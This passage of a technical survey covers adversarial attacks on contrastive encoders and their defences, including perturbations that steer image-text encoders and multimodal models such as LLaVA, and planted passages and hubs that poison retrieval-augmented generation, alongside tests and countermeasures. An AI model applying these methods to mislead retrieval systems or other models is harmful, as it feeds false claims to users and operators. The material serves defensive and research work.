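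Hardening an encoder can reduce its accuracy on clean images. Lei and colleagues cite a method, Gen-AF, that raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but cut clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their own defence, ZePAD, combines two hardened public encoders with a third trained only on the user's clean images, and relies on whichever is more confident. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 about level with the baseline and raised it from 79% to 95% on traffic signs.

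Much of that rise probably comes from the extra encoder trained on traffic signs. Lei and colleagues' attacker also works from the public encoder alone. Someone who knew about the whole system could attack all three encoders and the rule that chooses between them, so ZePAD's results aren't directly comparable with accuracies under AutoAttack.

### How to test a hardened encoder

An encoder can resist attacks on its embeddings and still fail when the attacker targets the classifier that uses them. Kowalczuk and colleagues hardened DINO with DeACL on ImageNet, then trained linear classifiers for other datasets. They attacked each system with PGD at 8/255, once to change the embedding and once to make the classifier wrong.

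| Test data | Clean accuracy | Attack on the embedding | Attack through the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

A linear classifier gives each class c a score $w_c \cdot f(x)$, where $w_c$ is the weight vector for that class. If the perturbation shifts the embedding by Δ, the lead of class a over class b changes by $(w_a - w_b)\cdot\Delta$. The attack on the embedding maximizes the length of Δ, regardless of direction, but a much shorter shift directly opposite to $w_a - w_b$ can reduce that lead more. The attack through the classifier searches for such a shift.

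Earlier tests of DeACL gave better results, but they used CIFAR-10 for pretraining, hardening and testing. Kowalczuk and colleagues think the change of dataset explains the failure. STL-10, where the hardened encoder did best, consists of ImageNet pictures. A team should therefore test on its own data. It should also test each task separately. In a test that required labelling every pixel of a photograph, the hardened encoder's overlap with the correct answer was 0.51 on clean pictures, 0.30 when the attack targeted the embedding and 0.02 when it targeted the task.

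The attack on the embedding is still worth running because it can reveal a weakness that may affect tasks nobody has built yet. However, failing to find a weakness this way does not prove that the encoder is robust.

Reports of robust accuracy should name the attack as well as the perturbation size. Gupta and colleagues' SimCLR network had 26.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255, but 0% under AutoAttack at the same size. The altered images should also be ones that an attacker could submit. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) rounded them to valid image files and still found DINOv2 extremely vulnerable.

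FGSM is useful mainly for ruling encoders out. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats it as a minimum test and cites a re-test of 49 published defences by AutoAttack's developers. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one defence, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

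AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and a defence may happen to block all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the usual advice to use several different attacks, adapt them to the defence and check that they have converged. For example, if a system cleans each picture before encoding it, the attack has to take the cleaning into account. *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes such a system, which reduces the number of colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack could fail even if the system is no more secure.

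Randomness can also make an encoder seem more robust than it is. Kim and colleagues averaged RoCL's output over many random augmentations of each picture, which helped slightly against perturbations computed on another model. But when the attack also averaged over augmentations, accuracy fell to 33.2%, below RoCL's 40.3% under PGD without averaging.

Some simple checks reveal a badly run attack. Accuracy should keep falling as the size limit grows and eventually reach zero, and PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same limit. PGD did less damage in Çağatan and colleagues' tests at 0.25/255, where SimCLR kept 26.6% accuracy under PGD and 24.3% under FGSM. Gupta and colleagues' PGD cut what appears to be the same encoder to 10.9%. Çağatan and colleagues' step size was probably too large for such a small limit.

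Running PGD for more steps is worth trying, but it isn't enough to establish that an encoder is robust. RoCL's accuracy fell only from 40.3% to 39.7% when Kim and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, but it fell to 28.4% under AutoAttack in Fan and colleagues' tests. A team with limited computing time would do better to run a wider range of attacks on fewer images. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error is about three percentage points, which is small compared with the difference a stronger attack can make.

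## Hardening image-text encoders against small input changes

An attacker can write any text, embed it with an image-text encoder, and compute a small change to a picture that moves the picture's embedding towards the text's. Every system that uses this encoder then treats the picture much as if it showed what the text describes.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, call such a picture an adversarial illusion. With f for the image encoder, g for the text encoder and t for the chosen text, the attacker's goal is

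$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every colour value } i$$

The target can also be a sound if the encoder family includes one for sound. ImageBind does, placing images, text, sound and thermal images in one space. Zhang and colleagues took 100 ImageNet pictures and aimed each at a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Largest change | Average cosine with the false label | Classified as the false label |
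|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |

Genuine pictures had an average cosine of only 0.29 with their own labels, partly because images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space. The perturbed pictures therefore matched their false labels far better than genuine pictures matched their true ones. An attacker can evade a detector that flags unusually high similarities by stopping the attack early. In another test, illusions with an average cosine of 0.26 still misled the classifier 98% of the time.

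The same attack worked in other uses of the encoder. A separate classifier recognised the attacker's class in 64% of the images generated from the embeddings of perturbed pictures, but the correct class in only 42% of those generated from clean embeddings. Sound clips were about as easy to misdirect towards a text, although ImageBind's training never paired sounds with text.

An attacker doesn't always need the target's weights. Illusions computed on a public CLIP transformer worked every time on ImageBind, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, but only 1% of the time on AudioCLIP, which uses a ResNet. When Zhang and colleagues computed each illusion on a transformer and a ResNet together, it worked 90% of the time on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP. They also attacked Titan, an embedding service that Amazon sells without releasing the weights, and succeeded on 21 of 50 pictures, with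 about 18,000 queries per picture at a cost of roughly a dollar.

### One pattern for many encoders

A single pattern that misleads one encoder on many pictures can also mislead other encoders. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed such patterns using up to 64 public CLIP encoders. The patterns changed no colour value by more than 12/255. They then tested the patterns on nine other encoders, including one trained with SigLIP's loss.

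A pattern's success is measured as the share of an encoder's clean score that it destroys, so a drop from 60% accuracy to 15% counts as a 75% loss. Averaged over eight datasets, the pattern reduced zero-shot classification scores by 76%, compared with 52% for the best earlier pattern. A pattern computed on only 16 encoders was nearly as harmful, with a 69% reduction.

Other patterns are designed to make the encoder match every picture to one chosen sentence. When that sentence was added to each dataset's list of classes, the encoder matched an average of 80% of pictures to it. The rate was 100% on CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes, and 57% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of these patterns, so a team can test how vulnerable its own encoder is without designing an attack.

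### Three losses for fine-tuning

The usual defence is to fine-tune the image encoder on perturbed images, choosing each change δ to raise the loss that training then lowers. Three of the main methods are TeCoA (2023), FARE (2024) and AdvFLYP, introduced in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They differ mostly in which loss they use.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{TeCoA:}\quad & -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_k))/\tau}} \\[6pt]
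\text{FARE:}\quad & \|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2 \\[6pt]
\text{AdvFLYP:}\quad & -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right], \quad s_{ij}=\cos\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(t_j)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In TeCoA, $t_y$ is a sentence naming the picture's class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and $k$ runs over the sentences for all classes. The method needs labelled pictures, usually from ImageNet, and pulls the embeddings of all dog pictures towards the embedding of the same sentence. In FARE, $f_0$ is the encoder before fine-tuning. The loss keeps the perturbed picture's embedding near the embedding $f_0$ gives the clean picture, so it needs neither labels nor text.

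AdvFLYP trains CLIP's image encoder on perturbed pictures, using CLIP's own loss and batches of image-caption pairs from the web. Each picture also serves as a negative for the other pairs in its batch, so AdvFLYP computes the perturbations for the whole batch together. The text encoder stays frozen. When Xing and colleagues trained it as well, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about four points.

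### How the methods compare

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, with each method, using perturbations of up to 1/255. AdvFLYP used a million image-text pairs from the web, while the other methods used ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy over 14 other datasets, on clean pictures and under AutoAttack at three perturbation sizes.

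| Fine-tuning | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% | 19.0% | 4.2% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

PMG-AFT adds a penalty to TeCoA for predictions on a perturbed picture that differ from the original model's or from those on the clean picture. The method in the last row adds the same kind of penalty to AdvFLYP, along with one on the embeddings. The penalty on predictions mainly improved robustness, and the one on embeddings mainly preserved clean accuracy.

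Of the hardened encoders, FARE keeps the most accuracy on clean inputs but is the least robust. The likely reason, as with DeACL, is that the loss limits how far an embedding moves but not in which direction.

Xing and colleagues also tried AdvFLYP with both penalties on a ViT-B/16, using 100,000 pairs. Its accuracy was 33.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 56.1% on clean pictures, again ahead of PMG-AFT. The ViT-B/32 reached 31.8% and 53.7% with the same amount of data. More data would probably help the ViT-B/16 too, since the ViT-B/32 gained about six points of robust accuracy when the training set grew to a million pairs.

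These averages combine very different results across datasets. With the ViT-B/32, the best version of AdvFLYP was 78.5% accurate under attack on STL-10's ten everyday classes, but 5.7% accurate on types of aircraft. On satellite photographs it was 11.5% accurate, about the same as guessing.

### The text matters more than the loss

AdvFLYP's advantage could come from its loss, its web pictures or its captions. Xing and colleagues first tried the contrastive loss on ImageNet with the usual class sentences, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's. This isn't surprising, because pictures of the same class share a sentence and become false negatives, with about 33 such pairs in a batch of 256.

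A language model then wrote a separate caption for each ImageNet picture. With both penalties, accuracy under attack rose to 36.9%, compared with 37.7% for web pairs. So most of the improvement over PMG-AFT's 33.9% seems to come from giving each picture its own description. A company with a large photo archive could get much of the benefit by captioning its own pictures.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, improve the text in another way. In a test on six kinds of animal, they found that perturbations computed against a short sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", always lowered a picture's similarity to that sentence but lowered its similarity to detailed descriptions only 65% of the time. An encoder trained on such perturbations is therefore trained against a weak attack.

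Their method, SAFT, has a language model write several descriptions of each class and keeps the five closest to the class name, which removes most invented details. It then computes the perturbation that most lowers the picture's average similarity to all five:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_m)\big) = \cos\text{-scaled } f(x+\delta)\cdot\bar g$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average of the five text embeddings after each is scaled to length 1, and the picture's embedding is also scaled to length 1. The five descriptions therefore act as a single target, $\bar g$, which represents the class better than one sentence does.

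Trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAFT had 35.4% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 across 15 other datasets, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR, whose loss it builds on. SAFT's lead was smaller under AutoAttack (30.1% against 28.9%). After training on the full ImageNet, SAFT was slightly less robust than PMG-AFT under PGD (30.8% against 32.8%) but much more accurate on clean images (63.1% against 55.0%).

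These results should be treated with caution, partly because the number of descriptions has an erratic effect. On the four datasets used to choose that number, SAFT's average accuracy under attack was 53.2% with five descriptions, 45.4% with four and 48.6% with six. Its predecessor, TGA-ZSR, averaged 47.1% on the same datasets, and SAFT did worse than that in half of the ten settings tried.

The AutoAttack figures are also in doubt. Xing and colleagues measured 37.9% accuracy for TGA-ZSR under PGD but 0.1% under AutoAttack, which suggests that the defence mostly obscures the gradients that PGD uses. In the SAFT paper, TGA-ZSR kept slightly more accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should do at least as much damage. The two teams trained on different data, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 29 points. Until someone resolves the conflict,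 anyone using SAFT should run their own AutoAttack test.

### Robust encoders inside multimodal language models

The language model in LLaVA and similar systems has learned to interpret one particular encoder's embeddings, so replacing that encoder with one that embeds pictures differently could make the model misread ordinary pictures. FARE is better suited to producing a replacement than TeCoA because its loss keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones. In principle, the owner can swap in a FARE encoder without retraining the language model.

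X-Transfer shows the damage such a swap has to prevent. Huang and colleagues added their pattern to pictures given to four multimodal models with ordinary encoders. The table gives the share of the clean score lost in captioning (MSCOCO) and question answering (OK-VQA).

| Model | Image encoder | Captioning | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53% | 28% |
| LLaVA-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 30% | 32% |
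| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 29% | 18% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64% | 54% |

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same image encoder, yet the pattern damaged OpenFlamingo's captions far more than LLaVA's. The rest of the model evidently affects robustness too, so measuring the encoder's robustness isn't enough to determine the whole system's.

A pattern can also push the model's text toward a sentence the attacker chooses. One pattern, made to produce a sentence about a flying great white shark, led LLaVA to describe a city at night as having a shark flying over it. The captions usually matched the attacker's sentence only loosely, with average phrase-overlap scores between 11 and 18 out of 100.

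Hardened encoders resist this kind of pattern well. FARE and TeCoA encoders trained on perturbations of up to 2/255 lost only 13% and 7% of their zero-shot accuracy to it. A language model that receives their embeddings should also benefit. But as with the image-only encoders, an attack through the full model may succeed even when an attack on the embedding fails. The owner should therefore test the assembled model, and compare its answers on clean pictures before and after switching to the hardened encoder.

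### The price in clean accuracy

An encoder that reacts less to small changes also picks up less fine detail, which hurts some tasks more than others. In Xing and colleagues' tests, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by only five points on STL-10, but by 28 points on a dataset of 101 dishes, many of which look alike. On the dishes, FARE lost about eight points and the best version of AdvFLYP lost 14.

Some of the accuracy loss comes from the training data. Fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 ImageNet pictures without any attack lowered its average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.5%. Fine-tuning it on the same number of image-text pairs from the web left it at 62.1%.

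We can use the averages at 1/255 to estimate how common attacks must be for hardening to improve overall accuracy. If a share q of incoming pictures is perturbed, the original CLIP's accuracy is about 62.0 × (1 − q), because it gets almost none of the perturbed pictures right. The best AdvFLYP encoder's accuracy is 55.8 × (1 − q) + 37.7 × q. The two are equal when q is about 14%. A private photo library will never receive that many perturbed pictures, so hardening would only make its search worse.

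Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a moderation filter because the few attacked pictures are the ones it is meant to stop. One compromise is to use the original encoder for trusted pictures and a hardened one for uploads from strangers. This means maintaining two encoders, which can't share an index unless their embeddings stay close.

### Larger changes and patches

Most of these methods train and test with a limit of 1/255. This is convenient for comparing methods, but attackers can exceed it, as the illusions on Titan did at 16/255. At 2/255 the hardened encoders lost between 46% and 84% of the accuracy they had at 1/255, and at 4/255 none kept more than 4.2%.

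The FARE and TeCoA encoders resisted X-Transfer's pattern at 12/255, but that pattern has to work on every picture, and the attackers computed it on ordinary encoders. AutoAttack tailors each change to one picture and the exact encoder under test. A perturbation size therefore means little without knowing what the attacker had access to. An attacker who also used hardened encoders to compute the pattern might do better than 13%.

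Training against one kind of change may give little protection against another. Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of universal perturbation by the share of zero-shot accuracy they destroyed:

| Perturbation | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value changes by at most 12/255 | 76% | 13% | 7% |
| Small total change, no limit on each value | 90% | 58% | 27% |
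| Patch | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Hardening made no difference against the patch, which can alter a few pixels completely and leave the rest unchanged. The 96% figure may overstate the danger of a small sticker. The researchers penalised large patches but set no maximum size, and the penalty was weakest for the patch computed on 64 encoders. Patches computed with stronger penalties on fewer encoders removed 50% to 56% of ordinary encoders' accuracy. A team should test patches of a fixed size that an attacker could plausibly use, and could also include them in training, as the backdoor repair GARD does.

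### Defences applied when the system is in use

Cleaning each picture before encoding it avoids retraining the encoder and can work very well against an attacker who doesn't expect the cleaning. Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the success rate of their illusions from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When they accounted for the compression while computing the illusions, the success rate rose to 88% on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

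Another defence compares a picture's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, since a fragile perturbation won't survive blurring or recolouring. On ImageBind, the average cosine similarity was 0.88 for clean pictures and 0.37 for illusions, so the two were easy to separate. Illusions designed to survive JPEG compression, but not to pass this check, averaged 0.78, close enough to the clean value that the ranges overlapped.

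Newer defences use generative models to rebuild the input. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) generate several cleaned versions of each input and combine the results by consensus. They report that this cut the success rate of illusion attacks on ImageBind to nearly zero and also improved the match between different kinds of input when there was no attack. The Platonic Defense corrects the embedding instead of the image.

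A generative model is harder for an attacker to account for than JPEG compression, especially if its output is random. An attacker with a copy of the generator can still compute a perturbation against the generator and encoder together. The near-zero figure is a reason to try the defence, but a team should test it with this combined attack before relying on it instead of a hardened encoder.

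## Protecting search built on contrastive embeddings

To manipulate a search system, an attacker may only have to add a document to its collection. A forum post or product review is enough if the system indexes it.

Text search often uses an encoder trained on positive pairs of questions and passages that answer them. The system returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from those passages, so a planted passage can put a false claim into the answer.

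### One vector that matches many questions

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some points are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. These points, known as hubs, occur naturally, but an attacker can also make one by crafting an item whose embedding lies near the middle of a group of question embeddings.

Suppose a phone shop's help search gets three questions about batteries, and the embeddings of any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The best genuine answer to each question has a similarity of 0.75 with it. An attacker adds a document whose embedding points in the same direction as the average of the three question embeddings. Its similarity to each question is the sum of that question's similarities to all three, including itself, divided by the length of the sum of the three unit-length embeddings. This is 2/√6, or about 0.82, so the planted document ranks first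 for all three questions.

For n questions with an average similarity of c between different ones, the average similarity to the centre is

$$\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}$$

With many questions, this approaches √c.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used the same idea against image search with ImageBind. ImageBind's text embeddings had an average similarity of 0.219 with one another, so the formula predicts about 0.47 for the centre, and they measured 0.454. Because of the gap between image and text embeddings, genuine images had an average similarity of only 0.311 with their own captions. A slightly perturbed image averaged 0.392 across all captions.

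One artificial hub, an image made using 100 random captions, was the top result for 21,136 of 25,000 captions in a gallery of 5,000 photographs. The strongest natural hub was the top result for 102 captions. Searches that start from an image were harder to manipulate. In a gallery of bird photographs, the hub came first for 5.5% of queries, though it was in the top ten for 88%.

### Planted passages in text search

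Text is harder to steer than an image because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could still manipulate search with strings of words whose embeddings lie near those of many questions. They planted such passages in Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The table gives the share of unseen questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results.

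| Encoder | Natural Questions, 1 passage | Natural Questions, 10 | Natural Questions, 50 | MS MARCO, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 34.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the Natural Questions collection, the attack affected at least half of the questions for every encoder. Passages made for one collection often worked in another, but almost never on a different encoder.

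Most attackers need their passages to appear for only some questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, focused on questions about one subject, such as Harry Potter. They tested nine encoders and eight subjects on MS MARCO. With six of the encoders, ten planted passages reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions, on average. Targeting questions on all subjects was much harder. With most encoders, 100 passages reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of questions.

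They then planted ten of the Harry Potter passages in a chat application that answered questions from the novels. It retrieved at least one of these passages for 65% of the 20 questions, and 35% of its answers turned negative about the character. Without the optimised words, the same negative text was retrieved for 5% of questions and changed no answers.

These success rates depend on the collection. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and found them much less effective on expanded versions of the standard datasets.

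### Why some encoders resist better

Some encoders rank passages by the dot product instead of cosine similarity. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors, so doubling the length of a passage's vector doubles its score for every question. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders using the dot product were generally more vulnerable, and that the planted passages had unusually long vectors. But the dot product can't fully explain the vulnerability, because all four encoders in the table above use it and their results differ enormously.

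Newer encoders did much better in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), which repeated the 50-passage test with an improved version of the 2023 attack:

| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These encoders can still be vulnerable despite the low figures. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a small Qwen3 encoder was about as vulnerable as the average when the attack concentrated on one subject. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) tested the same encoder with meaningless strings of characters, each fitted to one question using only the encoder's similarity scores. The string scored higher than the best genuine passage for 42% to 95% of questions, depending on the dataset. Across five encoders and seven datasets, the strings had the higher average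 score in 32 of 35 combinations.

How evenly the embeddings are spread also seems to matter. Among encoders that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models were easier to attack if they gave random texts high similarities. The formula for the centre suggests that this is because a central vector is closer to the questions when the questions are more similar to each other. The average similarity between questions is 0.74 for E5-large and 0.06 for MiniLM, so a central vector would have a similarity of about 0.86 with E5-large's questions and 0.25 with MiniLM's. Genuine passages also score higher with E5, but their best scores averaged only 0.81 to 0.85 for a smaller E5 model in Gupta's tests, so a central vector could compete with them.

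Training for uniformity should make such attacks harder. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that contrastive training spreads text embeddings more evenly, but that the effect varies among recent models, perhaps because classification and clustering benefit from tighter groups.

Even spacing gives little protection when the attacker targets only one question. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, placed ten vectors around a single question and tried to stop them with filters at entry. With MiniLM, the most evenly spread of five encoders, the planted vectors still took 8.3 of the top ten places on average. They don't have to match other questions, so their distance from those questions doesn't matter.

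### Filtering by likelihood or vector length

The operator can use a language model to estimate how likely a passage's wording is, and reject passages that look too improbable. GPT-2 separated the 2023 passages from genuine ones almost perfectly. However, when Ben-Tov and Sharif also optimised their passages for likelihood, the attack kept most of its success despite the filter.

Readable passages are an even bigger problem. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a likelihood filter had an AUC of 0.55 on Natural Questions, barely better than guessing, and 0.76 on another dataset. On financial questions, the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones. Pathak and Sharma found that a filter with a 1% false alarm rate caught all of their garbled passages and none of their readable ones.

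The filter can also reject useful material. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. A likelihood filter is still useful for a collection of ordinary prose, because it makes the attacker write readable text.

For dot-product encoders, the operator can cap the length of each passage's vector. Zhong and colleagues did this with Contriever on Natural Questions:

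| Maximum length | Normal retrieval accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.7% | 99.4% |
| 2.25 | 52.4% | 7.2% |
| 1.75 | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| All lengths equal | 49.8% | 0.0% |

A cap of 1.75 stops nearly all of this attack, with a loss of 3.3 percentage points. It would be less effective against an attack designed to use short vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a related defence that removes any passage whose vector is longer than those of all genuine passages. An attack that kept its vectors short still reached the top ten for 9.6% of questions, while earlier attacks had almost no success even without the filter. Neither defence helps an encoder that already uses cosine similarity.

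### Correcting for hubs

Another approach lowers the score of any item that matches too many questions. Querybank normalisation compares each item with a bank of typical queries. If s is the item's similarity to the current query and $p_1, \ldots, p_K$ are its highest similarities to queries in the bank, its new score is

$$\frac{e^{\beta s}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta p_k}}$$

where β sets the strength of the correction. A hub has high similarities throughout the bank, so the denominator is large and its score falls. The method applies the correction only when the top result is an item that also comes up for queries in the bank.

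Zhang and colleagues found that their general-purpose hub ranked first for 85% of captions without this correction and 0% with it. Accuracy on a gallery without a planted hub rose from 48.4% to 49.9%, because the correction also demotes natural hubs. It requires extra computation, since the system has to update its comparisons whenever the collection changes. A version more than 100 times faster left the hub in the top ten for 45% of captions, compared with 12% for the full version.

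The correction mostly failed against hubs aimed at a single subject, because a bank of typical queries contains few about that subject. These hubs still ranked first for 95% of the targeted captions, down from 100% without the correction.

Operators can also look for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that counts how often each item appears in the results of thousands of sample queries. In image collections of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs, the ten items ranked most suspicious included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. The scan could again miss hubs aimed at one subject. When 15 harmless general hubs were also present, they filled the review list, and the scan found none of the subject-specific ones. Scanning with queries from the targeted subject found them all.

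A hub stays active until someone runs a scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, instead test each document before it enters the index, using 5,571 sample questions. The system holds back any document that would reach the top ten for roughly four or more of these questions. This caught all of the general-purpose hubs and an average of 91% of hubs written as actual text, and added about 3% to indexing time.

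The test flagged about 1% of ordinary documents but 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that came up for the most questions. In a collection of 100,000, it would flag about 860 hubs, which people may use heavily. Someone has to review them, or the search loses some of its most useful documents.

### Adding keyword search

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. Contriever's planted passages affected none of the questions when Zhong and colleagues searched with BM25. A hybrid system combines both scores:

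$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{embedding score} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{keyword score}$$

after putting them on the same scale. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this on 67,941 documents from a computer security forum. Each attack planted two documents and succeeded if both reached the top five. Adding keyword search reduced success from 19 of 50 attacks to none, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

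When the attacker optimised for both scores, the success rate rose to between 20% and 44%. That test used only 2,000 documents, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the first result. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, both planted documents appeared in the search results in all 25 attacks, with or without keyword search. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, which makes them easier to notice, but they would still have reached the language model.

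Hybrid search often improves ordinary results, which is why it is already common and a sensible default. It probably does little against readable documents that repeat the question's words, since these also score well on keywords.

ColBERT keeps a separate vector for each word or part of a word, rather than one for the whole text. In a 2023 test, 50 planted passages reached its top 20 results for 11.5% of Natural Questions queries, or 20.1% when the passages were longer. Gupta's meaningless strings also did worse against a later version of ColBERT, where genuine passages outscored them on five of seven datasets. Comparing all these vectors takes more computation than comparing two.

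### Controlling who may add documents

Several documents that each look harmless can together control the answer to one question. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma wrote ten readable documents for each target question and added them to a collection of 100,000. The documents took all ten places in the results, and the language model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the questions. None looked like a hub, because each matched only one question. It also wouldn't help if the language model considered each passage separately and took the majority view, since no genuine passage remained in the results.

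They argue that no check at entry can reliably stop this, because a batch of planted documents can look just like a genuine upload on an obscure subject. Their best classifier caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. But they measured this against artificial batches, made by moving the embeddings of real documents to the kind of location an attacker would choose. The same classifier perfectly separated attacks from the real batches they tried, including ones on niche subjects. An operator whose genuine uploads rarely land in the locations attackers would choose might catch far more than 4.2% of attacks.

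Monitoring search results worked better. A genuine upload on a new subject tends to come up for many questions, while the planted documents come up for almost none except the target question. A detector that looked for recent documents with this pattern caught all the attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. An attacker could try to evade it by waiting until the documents are no longer recent, choosing a popular question, or submitting fake questions to make the documents look useful.

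Accepting documents only from trusted sources avoids much of the problem. Pathak and Sharma point out that this rule wrongly rejects no more than 1% of genuine documents only if at least 99% of them come from sources the operator already trusts. A company handbook can meet that standard. A public forum, which can't, could limit how many of the top results come from one account, which would force an attacker to maintain several accounts.

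Monitoring also requires a log of recent questions and the date each document arrived. An operator should start recording both before any sign of an attack, because the detector needs a history of normal use for comparison.
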